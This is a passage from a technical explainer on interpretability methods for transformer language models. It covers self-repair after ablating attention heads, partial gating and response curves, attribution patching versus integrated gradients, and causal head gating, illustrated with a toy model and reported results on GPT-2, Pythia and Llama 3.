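If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Some of it came from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division increases what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating the number as precise. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the stream's size, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the normalisation fixed.

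They also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. In the toy model, zeroing d lowered L by 3 when e was independent. Suppose instead that e outputs 1 only if d does. Zeroing d now removes both the +3 and the −3, so L stays at 3 and the single ablation does not reveal d's contribution.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39 per cent of GPT-2 small's self-repair on the indirect object identification (IOI) task to two negative heads. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so when a researcher ablates the earlier heads, the negative heads have less to suppress. The backup heads appeared to work differently.

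### Newer measurements of self-repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the effects of an ablation into parts that can be added up. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and measured

**remaining harm = removed contribution − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation**

When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the backup response, which is the net change in everything outside the ablated and suppressing heads. Normalisation accounted for almost all of the rest.

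Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the ablations so that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, ending slightly above its original logit difference, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 below its original. One reason is that the smaller model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model can recover more when that suppression weakens. Removing the same direct contribution can therefore seem harmless in one model but important in another. They tested only one task, although a second model family, OPT, showed the same trend.

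Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the components that appear to repair the damage, which they call *counterweights*, were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. In four models that judge statements true or false, they altered the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict and measured 81 later neurons and similar units. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the alteration, as one would expect if the connections were already active before the alteration. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

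The proportions may not apply more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues only considered units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Gupta and colleagues' figures do not show how widely the proportions apply, because their backup response combines components that start helping with components that stop hurting.

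Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Pairs somewhat like d and e may therefore be widespread, though they would cancel much less exactly. GPT-2, the field's usual test model, did not show this pattern between whole layers, so it may be a poor guide to how common the pattern is.

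### Does a small effect mean that the component did not matter?

McGrath and colleagues give two simple cases in which removing a component has no effect. Suppose the output is x + f, where x is the component's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is a later component's response. In the erasure case, f always equals −x, so x has no net influence and the output is 0 with or without it. In the backup case, f is 0 while x is intact but becomes u when x is missing. The output is u either way, but x produces all of it in the intact run and the later component produces all of it after the ablation.

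A small effect shows that the model can do without the component under the conditions tested, but not that the component did nothing in the intact model. A component with a working backup can be the main cause of the intact model's answer and still be unnecessary. To distinguish backup from erasure, a researcher can hold later components at their original outputs while ablating the one in question. The output then falls to 0 in the backup case and to −u in the erasure case, because there the later component still subtracts the contribution that ablation removed. A researcher can also check the later component in the intact run, where it is active only in the erasure case.

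Rushing and Nanda think repair is a manageable problem when the aim is only to decide which components belong in a circuit. Repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. This argument is reasonable for average effects over ordinary text, but less reassuring for a narrow task in a small model, as the full recovery in Pythia 410M shows.

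Ablating again after removing the main components can expose their backups. In the toy model, removing b has no effect at first but has an effect of 1 once a is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by this growth in effect. The ranking placed a known backup head above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure fell to 43 per cent when the heads removed first were a random set whose removal did similar damage. The method therefore depends on identifying the main components beforehand. Adding four wrong heads to the correct set lowered its score to 74 per cent.

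Some behaviours have no backup that this kind of search can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched the remaining edges of four models for new circuits. These recovered almost none of the behaviour. This supports the claim that the original circuits were necessary, although the paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

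## What does turning a component down part of the way show?

Hard ablation measures a behaviour twice, once with a component intact and once with it replaced. Soft masking also measures the behaviour with the component partly replaced. In its simplest form, which needs no training, a researcher sets a gate by hand to several values from 1 (intact) to 0 (fully replaced) and measures the behaviour at each. Plotting the behaviour against the gate value gives a *response curve*.

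### Response curves

Suppose a gate g scales parts of the toy model, with zero as the reference value. Scaling c gives L = 1 + 2g, a straight line. Scaling a and b together gives L = 2 + min(1, 2g), which stays at 3 until g falls below 0.5.

| Gate | L when g scales c | L when g scales a and b | L when g scales d and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
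| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Hard ablation gives only the first and last rows. When a and b are at half strength, L is still 3, not the 2.5 one would expect from those two rows. At full strength, a and b together send twice the signal the model can use, so halving both leaves L unchanged.

A response curve can still miss what ablation misses. Scaling component a alone gives a flat line because b is enough, and scaling d and e together gives a flat line because they cancel at every strength. If c always outputs 1, using its mean as the reference value also gives a flat line.

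*Conditional Co-Ablation* found a graded response in GPT-2 small by removing increasing numbers of whole heads instead of scaling them. The study removed up to three main name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task. The backup heads responded more strongly as more main heads were removed. With all three removed, the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

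*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suppressed attention sinks in image generators at five strengths, up to full ablation. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention. The response curves were flat, with no statistically significant change in either of two automatic image scores at any strength. This makes it less likely that partial suppression does harm that full ablation fails to reveal. However, the confidence intervals for one score were wide, so a small loss is still possible.

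### The slope at full strength

Measuring a full curve takes several runs for every component. Finding the slope at full strength takes much less computation, because one backward pass (the calculation gradient descent uses to find slopes) gives it for every gate at once.

Let h be a component's own output and r its reference value, so that a gate m produces mh + (1 − m)r. A small increase in m moves this output by that amount times (h − r). The chain rule then gives

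**slope of L in m = (h − r) · (slope of L in the component's output)**

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. Ablation moves m from 1 to 0. If the slope were constant over that range, L would fall by the slope at m = 1, so this slope is a first-order estimate of how much ablation lowers L.

In the toy model, the slopes for a, b, c, d and e are 0, 0, 2, 3 and −3. Each slope equals the drop in L from removing that component alone, because L is linear in each gate while the others stay at 1. When a and b are scaled together, the slope misestimates the effect of removing both, because it is 0 at full strength but removing them lowers L by 1.

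Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this slope to decide which attention heads a model could do without. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and scored the head by

**importance = average over examples of |slope of the loss in the gate|**

They defined the gates as either 0 or 1 but differentiated the loss as if the gates could take values in between. With a reference value of zero, the slope of the loss with respect to a head's gate is the head's output times the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps examples with opposite signs from cancelling, but it also discards the direction of the effect, so d and e in the toy model would both score 3.

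Michel and colleagues first zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention made a statistically significant difference, and zeroing any one of four of those improved the translations. They then removed heads in steps of 10 per cent, lowest scores first. They could remove up to 20 per cent of the translation model's heads, and 40 per cent of those in the language model BERT, without noticeable harm.

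Ordering the heads by slope worked better than ordering them by the measured loss from single ablations. The slope is only an estimate of that loss, but neither score predicts what happens when many heads are removed at once. The slope score takes the absolute value on each example, while single ablation compares overall performance, where gains and losses can offset each other.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses a similar score and gives an upper bound on how much masking several heads can raise the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring heads minimizes the bound's first-order term, but the scores do not capture its quadratic term. The paper adds that two heads with very different attention patterns can receive similar scores if their outputs are comparable, so the score does not indicate what a head does.

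*Attribution patching* makes the same estimate but takes the reference value from a counterfactual input. Edge attribution patching, which Chen and colleagues tested on redundant edges, applies it to connections. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *AtP* (2024) that attribution patching scores every component on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas real patching needs a forward pass for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

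### Averaging the slope along a path

The slope at full strength describes only one end of the curve, whereas *integrated gradients* average the slope over the whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method for input features such as pixels and motivated it with the function min(1, x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient there attributes none of the rise to x. The redundant term in the toy model is the same function, with x = a + b.

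For components, we can move all the gates together from 0 to 1. At a common setting t,

**L(t) = 2t + min(1, 2t) + 3t − 3t**

The slope in a's gate is 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 above it, so it averages 0.5. The same is true of b. The slopes for c, d and e never change.

| Component | Slope at full strength | Path average | Loss when removed alone | Gain when restored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
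| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| e | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The path averages add up to 3, the full value of L, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. The slopes at full strength add up to only 2. Completeness follows from the chain rule. When all the gates move together, the slope of L in t is the sum of the slopes in the separate gates, so the averages of those slopes along the path add up to L(1) − L(0), here 3 − 0.

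The 0.5 for a is between its loss and its gain in the table, but it doesn't predict either one. It is a's share of a total, and the share depends on the path. If the researcher restored a fully before restoring b, a's share would be the whole 1 and b's would be 0.

The shares also depend on the size of the outputs. Suppose b output 3 instead of 1. Either component alone could still bring the redundant term to its maximum, but the straight path would assign 0.25 to a and 0.75 to b. Averaging over the two orders in which they could be restored would assign 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example and call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

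They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such uniqueness results hold only for a path and a class of methods fixed in advance, so researchers still have to choose both.

Versions of this method for components differ in what they change. Arora and colleagues describe one that blends the two inputs in changing proportions and averages each component's slope along the way. Another changes one component at a time and leaves the rest intact. The exact average then equals the effect of ablating that component alone, so a scores 0 again. With averaging, the redundant components a and b get credit only when they change together.

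### Testing slopes against real ablations

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways attribution patching overlooks important components, one of which is saturated attention. A head computes a score for each token and converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/α), which is about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A replacement that raises the score by 6 can therefore redirect the head's attention even though the slope at the starting point is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network.

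The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If its direct effect on the output is 1 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent changes the total to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate with the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero. They also use real patching to check the components with the highest estimates, which catches overestimates but misses any component whose estimate was too low for it to be checked.

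In recent papers, estimated effects agree with the effects of real interventions to very different degrees. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and text, and found a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A good result in one model is therefore weak evidence that the estimate will work in another. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.72 between estimated and exact effects across 56 heads chosen for closer study. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) took slopes with its gates at 1 and reported close agreement on 50 examples, especially for heads with large effects.

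LayerNorm, the step that normalises the residual stream, was one suspected source of error in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small and training the model further to work without it. Attribution patching did not become more accurate, which suggests that the error comes from other nonlinear parts of the network.

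Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the later network responds to the altered output. For a replacement that moves the output by δ, they write

**true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder**

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. They compared estimates with real patching on the five heads that had the largest real effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. Their version of integrated gradients moved each head separately and averaged ten slopes.

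| Model and task | Error of attribution patching | Error of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Averaging almost eliminates the error on IOI but barely helps on factual recall. This is surprising, because a fine enough average along a head's own path should equal its real effect. Either these curves bend too sharply for ten points to capture, or the estimates and the patching runs differed in some other way.

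Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher studies. On IOI, a GPT-2 head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score, the size of the second-derivative term divided by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

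Second derivatives would not help with the joint gate on a and b, because its curve is flat at full strength. The slope and the second derivative are both 0 there, so the correction adds nothing. GPT-2 small's backup heads pose a similar problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked a backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time using real ablation, but only 65 per cent of the time using attribution patching and 58 per cent using a form of integrated gradients. Taking slopes after removing the main heads raised the figure to 77 per cent, and comparing slopes before and after the removal raised it to 94 per cent, the same as real ablation. The difficulty in finding these backups therefore came mainly from the state in which the researchers took the slopes, not from the use of slopes.

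Other gradient scores can instead overrate redundant components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, ranked the 20 components of small transformers by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and compared this ranking with one from mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for models that reverse a sequence and 0.27 for models that sort one. In the sorting models, removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. This score measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, not in a gate, so the result does not apply directly to Michel and colleagues' score or to attribution patching.

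### What a gate of 0.4 means

Setting a gate to 0.4 may produce an output that the model never produces on its own, so the effect, though real, may reveal little about how the model normally works. For example, if a head outputs one vector for "Mary" and another for "John", a mixture of 40 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other may not represent any name. Full replacement with a counterfactual value at least inserts something that the head outputs on a real prompt. Kramár and colleagues define a component's effect using only such values, which excludes zero and mean ablation and would also exclude most partial gates. Integrated gradients also passes through these mixed states, so unusual behaviour there can affect its scores.

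Setting a component's gate to 0.4 is different from keeping the component with probability 0.4. Keeping a and b on 40 per cent of runs and zeroing both on the rest gives an average L of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, while setting both gates to 0.4 gives L = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. The gate value also doesn't measure how important a component is or how much of its importance is left. With a gate of 0.4, c retains 40 per cent of its effect on L, while a and b together retain 80 per cent.

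Later normalisation can also undo the scaling, much as it contributes to self-repair. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and dividing the halved vector (1.5, 2) by its length, 2.5, gives the same result. Normalisation reverses much of the change when a gate scales a component that supplies most of the stream, but little of it when the component supplies only a small part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* separated out the effect of normalisation by holding the divisors at their original values, and its ranking of backup heads improved from 94 to 98 per cent.

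The effect of a partial gate also depends on where it acts. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, split a model's logits into the direct contributions of its heads and MLP blocks and put a trained weight on each. A weight of 0.4 shrinks a head's direct contribution after normalisation and leaves every other component's output unchanged. A gate of 0.4 on the head's output also changes what later layers receive, so they may respond differently. The same distinction applies to weights set by hand.

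Partial scaling still has advantages over complete removal. A small reduction keeps the network close to its normal state, so it measures how the intact model responds, whereas ablation measures what the rest of the model can do without the component. The response curve can also help distinguish explanations of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that later neurons responded proportionally, and took this as evidence that the neurons' connections were already active before the intervention. If a backup started only after the component had lost most of its strength, its response curve would bend. Measuring only with the component fully on and fully off may not distinguish the two cases.

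## What do gates fitted to a whole dataset show?

Setting gates by hand works for one component or a small group. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test every combination. *Causal head gating* uses gradient descent to set a gate for every head at once, so that the model performs as well as possible on a whole dataset. Nam and colleagues designed it for exploring a model without first guessing what any head does.

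### Fitting the gates three times

Each head's gate G multiplies its output before the layer combines its heads, and the MLP blocks keep running at full strength. Training adjusts only the gates, to minimize

**loss = −Σ log P(target text | prompt, G) − λ Σ logit(G)**

The first term is the next-token loss, which is low when the gated model gives the target text a high probability. The second is a penalty summed over all heads. Here logit(g) means log(g / (1 − g)), not a token's score. It is 0 at g = 0.5, positive above that and negative below. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip the penalty so that the next-token loss stays dominant.

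The penalty is needed because training on the task alone doesn't move the gate of a head that has no effect on the task. Without a penalty, a gate near 1 could therefore belong either to an essential head or to an irrelevant one whose gate was never lowered. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from those gates, they then run two more fits, one with a positive λ, which gives the values G⁺, and one with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. Because both fits start from the same gates, differences between them should come from the penalty.

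The method needs only prompts and target texts, not counterfactual inputs, so it can handle long solutions to varied maths problems, for which matched pairs would be very hard to write. The software's documentation on PyPI, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, advises scoring only the target and not any worked examples in the prompt.

The settings determine how much a head must contribute to keep a high gate despite the penalty. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used the method to look for heads behind confident wrong answers. They clipped each logit to between −4 and 4, which corresponds to gates of 0.018 and 0.982, and set the penalty to 0.1 times the average logit. With 1,024 heads, moving one gate from one limit to the other changes the penalty by 0.1 × 8 / 1,024, or about 0.0008. When the penalty pushes gates down, a head keeps a high gate only if closing it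 would raise the average loss per token by more than roughly that amount. A head classed as "irrelevant" may therefore still have an effect that is below the threshold set by the researcher.

### Sorting heads into roles

The two penalized fits give each head a role and a score between 0 and 1:

| Role | G⁺ (pushed towards 1) | G⁻ (pushed towards 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
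| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

If a gate stays high while the penalty pushes it down, the head must be lowering the next-token loss. If it stays low while the penalty pushes it up, the head must be raising that loss. If the gate follows the penalty in both directions, the head has little effect on the loss.

This table follows the one in Nam and colleagues' paper, but the paper's text gives a different formula for irrelevance, G⁻ × (1 − G⁺). Only the table's version makes sense, because the text's formula is high only if a gate opens when pushed closed and closes when pushed open. An irrelevant head has G⁺ near 1 and G⁻ near 0, so the table's formula gives about 1 × 1 = 1, while the text's gives about 0 × 0 = 0.

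The labels also vary between sources. Ren et al. and PyPI both call a head "interfering" if its gate is low under downward pressure and high under upward pressure, which is the pattern for irrelevance in the table above. A head that hurts the task can't show this pattern, because the next-token loss would resist the upward push. Comparisons between results are more reliable when they use the gate values as well as the labels.

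### Fitted gates on the toy model

Suppose training maximizes L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, with a small penalty on the gates and zero as the reference value. Components c and d raise L, so their gates go to 1 and stay there even when the penalty pushes gates down. Component e lowers L, so its gate goes to 0 and stays there even when the penalty pushes gates up. This gives L = 2 + 1 + 3 − 0 = 6, twice the intact model's 3. The fitted gates therefore show how to get the highest score from the model's components, not how the intact model gets its own score. They do identify d as facilitating and e as interfering, although the effects of d and e cancel in the intact model.

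The redundant pair is less straightforward. An upward push takes a and b to 1. A downward push lowers both until they sum to 1, because L falls if they go any further. From there, a could have any gate g as long as b has 1 − g. Every such split gives the same L, and also the same penalty:

**logit(g) + logit(1 − g) = log(g / (1 − g)) + log((1 − g) / g) = 0**

The loss does not favour one split over another, so the split depends on the starting values. With plain gradient descent on the logits, the penalty lowers both logits at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same. If the unpenalized fit leaves a at 0.9 and b at 0.7, their logits are 2.20 and 0.85, a difference of 1.35. The logits end up at 0.675 and −0.675, which gives gates of 0.66 and 0.34.

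| Component | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 |
| b | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, this run labels a facilitating and b irrelevant. Swapping their starting values would reverse the labels. Neither label describes the intact model, in which a and b are interchangeable.

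PyPI calls the heads with high G⁻ "necessary", but a high G⁻ shows only that a head matters once the penalty has turned other heads down. Component a matters in this sense in this run, although removing it from the intact model changes nothing. Comparing several runs can show that a and b are substitutes, because a's gate is high whenever b's is low.

### Tests on Llama 3 models

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four Llama 3 models: one with 1 billion parameters, two with 3 billion (one trained further to follow instructions) and one with 8 billion. They used three tasks (syntax, commonsense questions and maths problems) and repeated each fit with 10 random seeds.

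To check the heads' roles, they set the gates to G⁺ and ranked the heads by each score. Working down each ranking, they compared the target text's log-probability with the heads fully on and fully off. Switching off facilitating heads lowered it, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no such heads were left. This shows that the scores predict the effects of real ablations, including those of many heads together. However, the other gates stayed at their fitted values, so the check doesn't show what the same heads do in the intact model.

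Ren and colleagues applied their labels more bluntly, zeroing some heads and leaving the others at full strength. They fitted gates to questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly and confidently. The intact model answers about 60 per cent of their sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, correctly. Zeroing the heads they called interfering, which Nam and colleagues call irrelevant, reduced accuracy to 43 per cent. Zeroing every head except the facilitating ones reduced it to 24 per cent, about the same as guessing among four answers.

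These results are a reason not to treat a fitted mask as a list of heads to keep. They don't refute the original check, because Ren and colleagues typically fitted their gates on fewer than 50 examples and rounded partial gates to 0 or 1. Their final method zeroes only six to eight heads, and accuracy stays at about 61 per cent.

The share of heads in each role depended on the task. Averaged over the models, Nam and colleagues found these percentages of heads with a score of at least 0.5:

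| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Maths | 52.6% | 39.0% |

They suggest that maths needs more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. The maths targets are also much longer, which could also affect the result. The loss as written sums log-probabilities over the whole target text, so a long solution counts for more against the same penalty than a short answer does. More heads would then keep high gates even if each one mattered no more per token.

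Nam and colleagues report similar proportions in all four models, with correlations of at least 0.95 between models for every task and score. Since the models have different numbers of heads, these correlations presumably compare the spread of scores rather than the scores of corresponding heads. They suggest that the models use similar proportions of their heads for a task, but don't show whether the models use those heads in the same way.

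### Why repeated runs disagree

The roles of individual heads were much less stable. Across the tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the 10 runs, but few kept either role in all of them. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in any run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
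| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

The runs still agree more than chance would predict. If each syntax run had marked a random 25.6 per cent of the heads as facilitating, about 95 per cent of heads would have been marked in at least one of the 10 runs, and practically none in all 10. The actual figures are around 70 and 1 per cent. Both columns also depend on the number of runs, because each extra run can only raise the "any" figure and lower the "every" figure.

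Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Likewise, in the toy model, components c and d are facilitating in every run because they have no substitutes, while a and b are facilitating only in some runs.

Substitution alone does not explain why heads switch between helping and hurting. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1 per cent of heads were facilitating in at least one syntax run and 57.2 per cent were interfering in at least one, so at least 29.3 per cent must have been both, presumably mostly in different runs. The toy model would show the same switching if the redundant term peaked at a + b = 1. A run that reached a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would stay near those values under either penalty, making a facilitating and b interfering, and another run could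 reverse them. A next-token loss can have such a peak, because pushing too strongly towards one answer makes the model overconfident on prompts where that answer is wrong.

Disagreement could also mean that some runs stopped at worse solutions. Comparing the next-token loss each run reached would help check this, since equally good substitutes should reach about the same loss.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide independent evidence that a model can contain very different sufficient subsets. They trained on-or-off masks over the connections of GPT-2 for the IOI task, with an extra penalty for reusing connections found earlier. With either of two subsets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, the model chose the right name every time while all other connections were set to zero. The two subsets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections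 in the two. As the search continued to 20 subsets, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

This supports the idea that runs with different seeds can find different subsets that work equally well. But the search was designed to find dissimilar subsets, so their small overlap does not show how much the subsets from ordinary runs would differ. The result also leaves open whether the intact model uses all these subsets.

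One response is to describe all the masks that work instead of fitting a single one. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) infers how probable each on-or-off mask is, given that the model succeeds at the task. In the toy model, if success means keeping the redundant term at 1 and all four settings of a and b are equally likely beforehand, success rules out only the setting with both off. Component a is on in two of the three remaining settings, and always on when b is off. This distribution shows that a and b are redundant, whereas a single fitted mask shows only one setting that works.

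### Comparison with causal mediation analysis

Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with *causal mediation analysis* on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. This method tests a specific idea about what a head does by moving its output between matched prompts. In one set of tests, each prompt gave 10 examples of a task, such as producing a word's opposite. They shuffled the example answers to break the pattern, then put back each head's output from the unshuffled prompt to see which heads restored the right answer. In the other set, they looked for heads involved in continuing abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB.

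They expected mediation analysis to miss many relevant heads but rarely to pick irrelevant ones, so the heads it picked should also have high facilitation scores. Those heads did score higher on average than the remaining heads, by 8.5 standard errors for the six example-based tasks and 11.2 for the abstract patterns.

However, each head's score was its maximum over 10 fits for each example-based task and 20 for the patterns. Nam and colleagues chose the maximum because a head may belong to one sufficient group and not another. This reasonably tests whether a head belongs to any such group, but it makes high scores easy to get. On the syntax task, 72.8 per cent of this model's heads reached 0.5 in at least one of 10 fits. A head picked by mediation analysis could be irrelevant in nine of the 10 fits and still count as agreement.

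Taking the maximum raises the scores of both groups, so it can either widen or narrow the gap between them. Suppose the picked heads are facilitating in 30 per cent of runs and the others in 10 per cent. The chance of being facilitating at least once in 10 runs is 97 per cent for the picked heads and 65 per cent for the others, so the gap grows from 20 points to 32. If the rates are 60 and 30 per cent instead, the chances are almost 100 and 97 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 3.

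The large differences are therefore evidence that the two methods overlap, but they don't show that a single fit would find the heads that mediation analysis finds. The average score over all fits would be a better test of that. The comparison is also one-sided, because it treats a high score for a head that mediation analysis did not pick as an omission by mediation analysis, not as an error in the gates.

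### Separating instructions from examples

Fitted gates indicate which heads help with a task but not what they contribute. To produce an opposite after seeing 10 examples, a model has to work out that the task is opposites and also know the opposite of the word. The gates combine the heads for both jobs. Nam and colleagues try to separate them with a contrastive version, which fits one mask to two forms of the same task:

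**contrastive loss = loss on the form to keep − loss on the form to forget**

One form presents 10 examples, and the other a written instruction. A mask that lowers this loss preserves performance on one form and destroys it on the other. Nam and colleagues put the same penalty in both terms, so it cancels out in the formula as printed. The loss also has no lower limit, because the mask can keep lowering it by worsening performance on the forgotten form.

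They fitted each mask on five of the six example-based tasks and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy on the forgotten form generally collapsed, even though the mask had never been fitted to that task. Results on the form they wanted to keep were mixed:

| Held-out task | Kept instructions, forgot examples | Kept examples, forgot instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Not robust | Not robust |
| Capitalizing | Not robust | Robust |
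| Country to capital | Robust | Not robust |
| English to French | Robust | Robust |
| Present to past tense | Robust | Robust |
| Singular to plural | Not robust | Robust |

Only two of the six tasks showed good separation between examples and instructions in both directions. On the singular-to-plural task, a mask meant to preserve accuracy with examples lowered it from 98 to 92 per cent and lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 0. The opposite mask, meant to preserve accuracy with instructions, lowered accuracy with examples from 98 to 0 but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21.

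The transfer to new tasks is the strongest part of this result because it means the masks affect how the model learns what to do, not just the words they were fitted on. The failures are harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues suggest that some heads may serve both to understand a task and to carry it out, in which case no mask could separate the two completely. But because the loss keeps falling as damage to the forgotten form increases, the masks may also have switched off shared heads when a gentler mask would have been enough.

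## How is an on-or-off mask trained by gradient descent?

The gates in causal head gating can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, so a researcher who wants a circuit still has to decide which heads belong to it. An alternative is to train a mask whose entries are all 0 or 1, so that it specifies the circuit directly.

A mask over n components has 2ⁿ possible settings. For the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, that is about 9 × 10⁴⁶, too many to try. Gradient descent avoids such a search by following slopes, but an on-or-off choice has no useful slope. Suppose a component is on whenever its trainable score is above 0. Raising the score from 1 to 1.1 leaves the component on and the model's output unchanged, so the slope is zero. At a score of 0 the output jumps, so the slope is undefined. The number of components kept has the same problem, because it changes only in whole steps.

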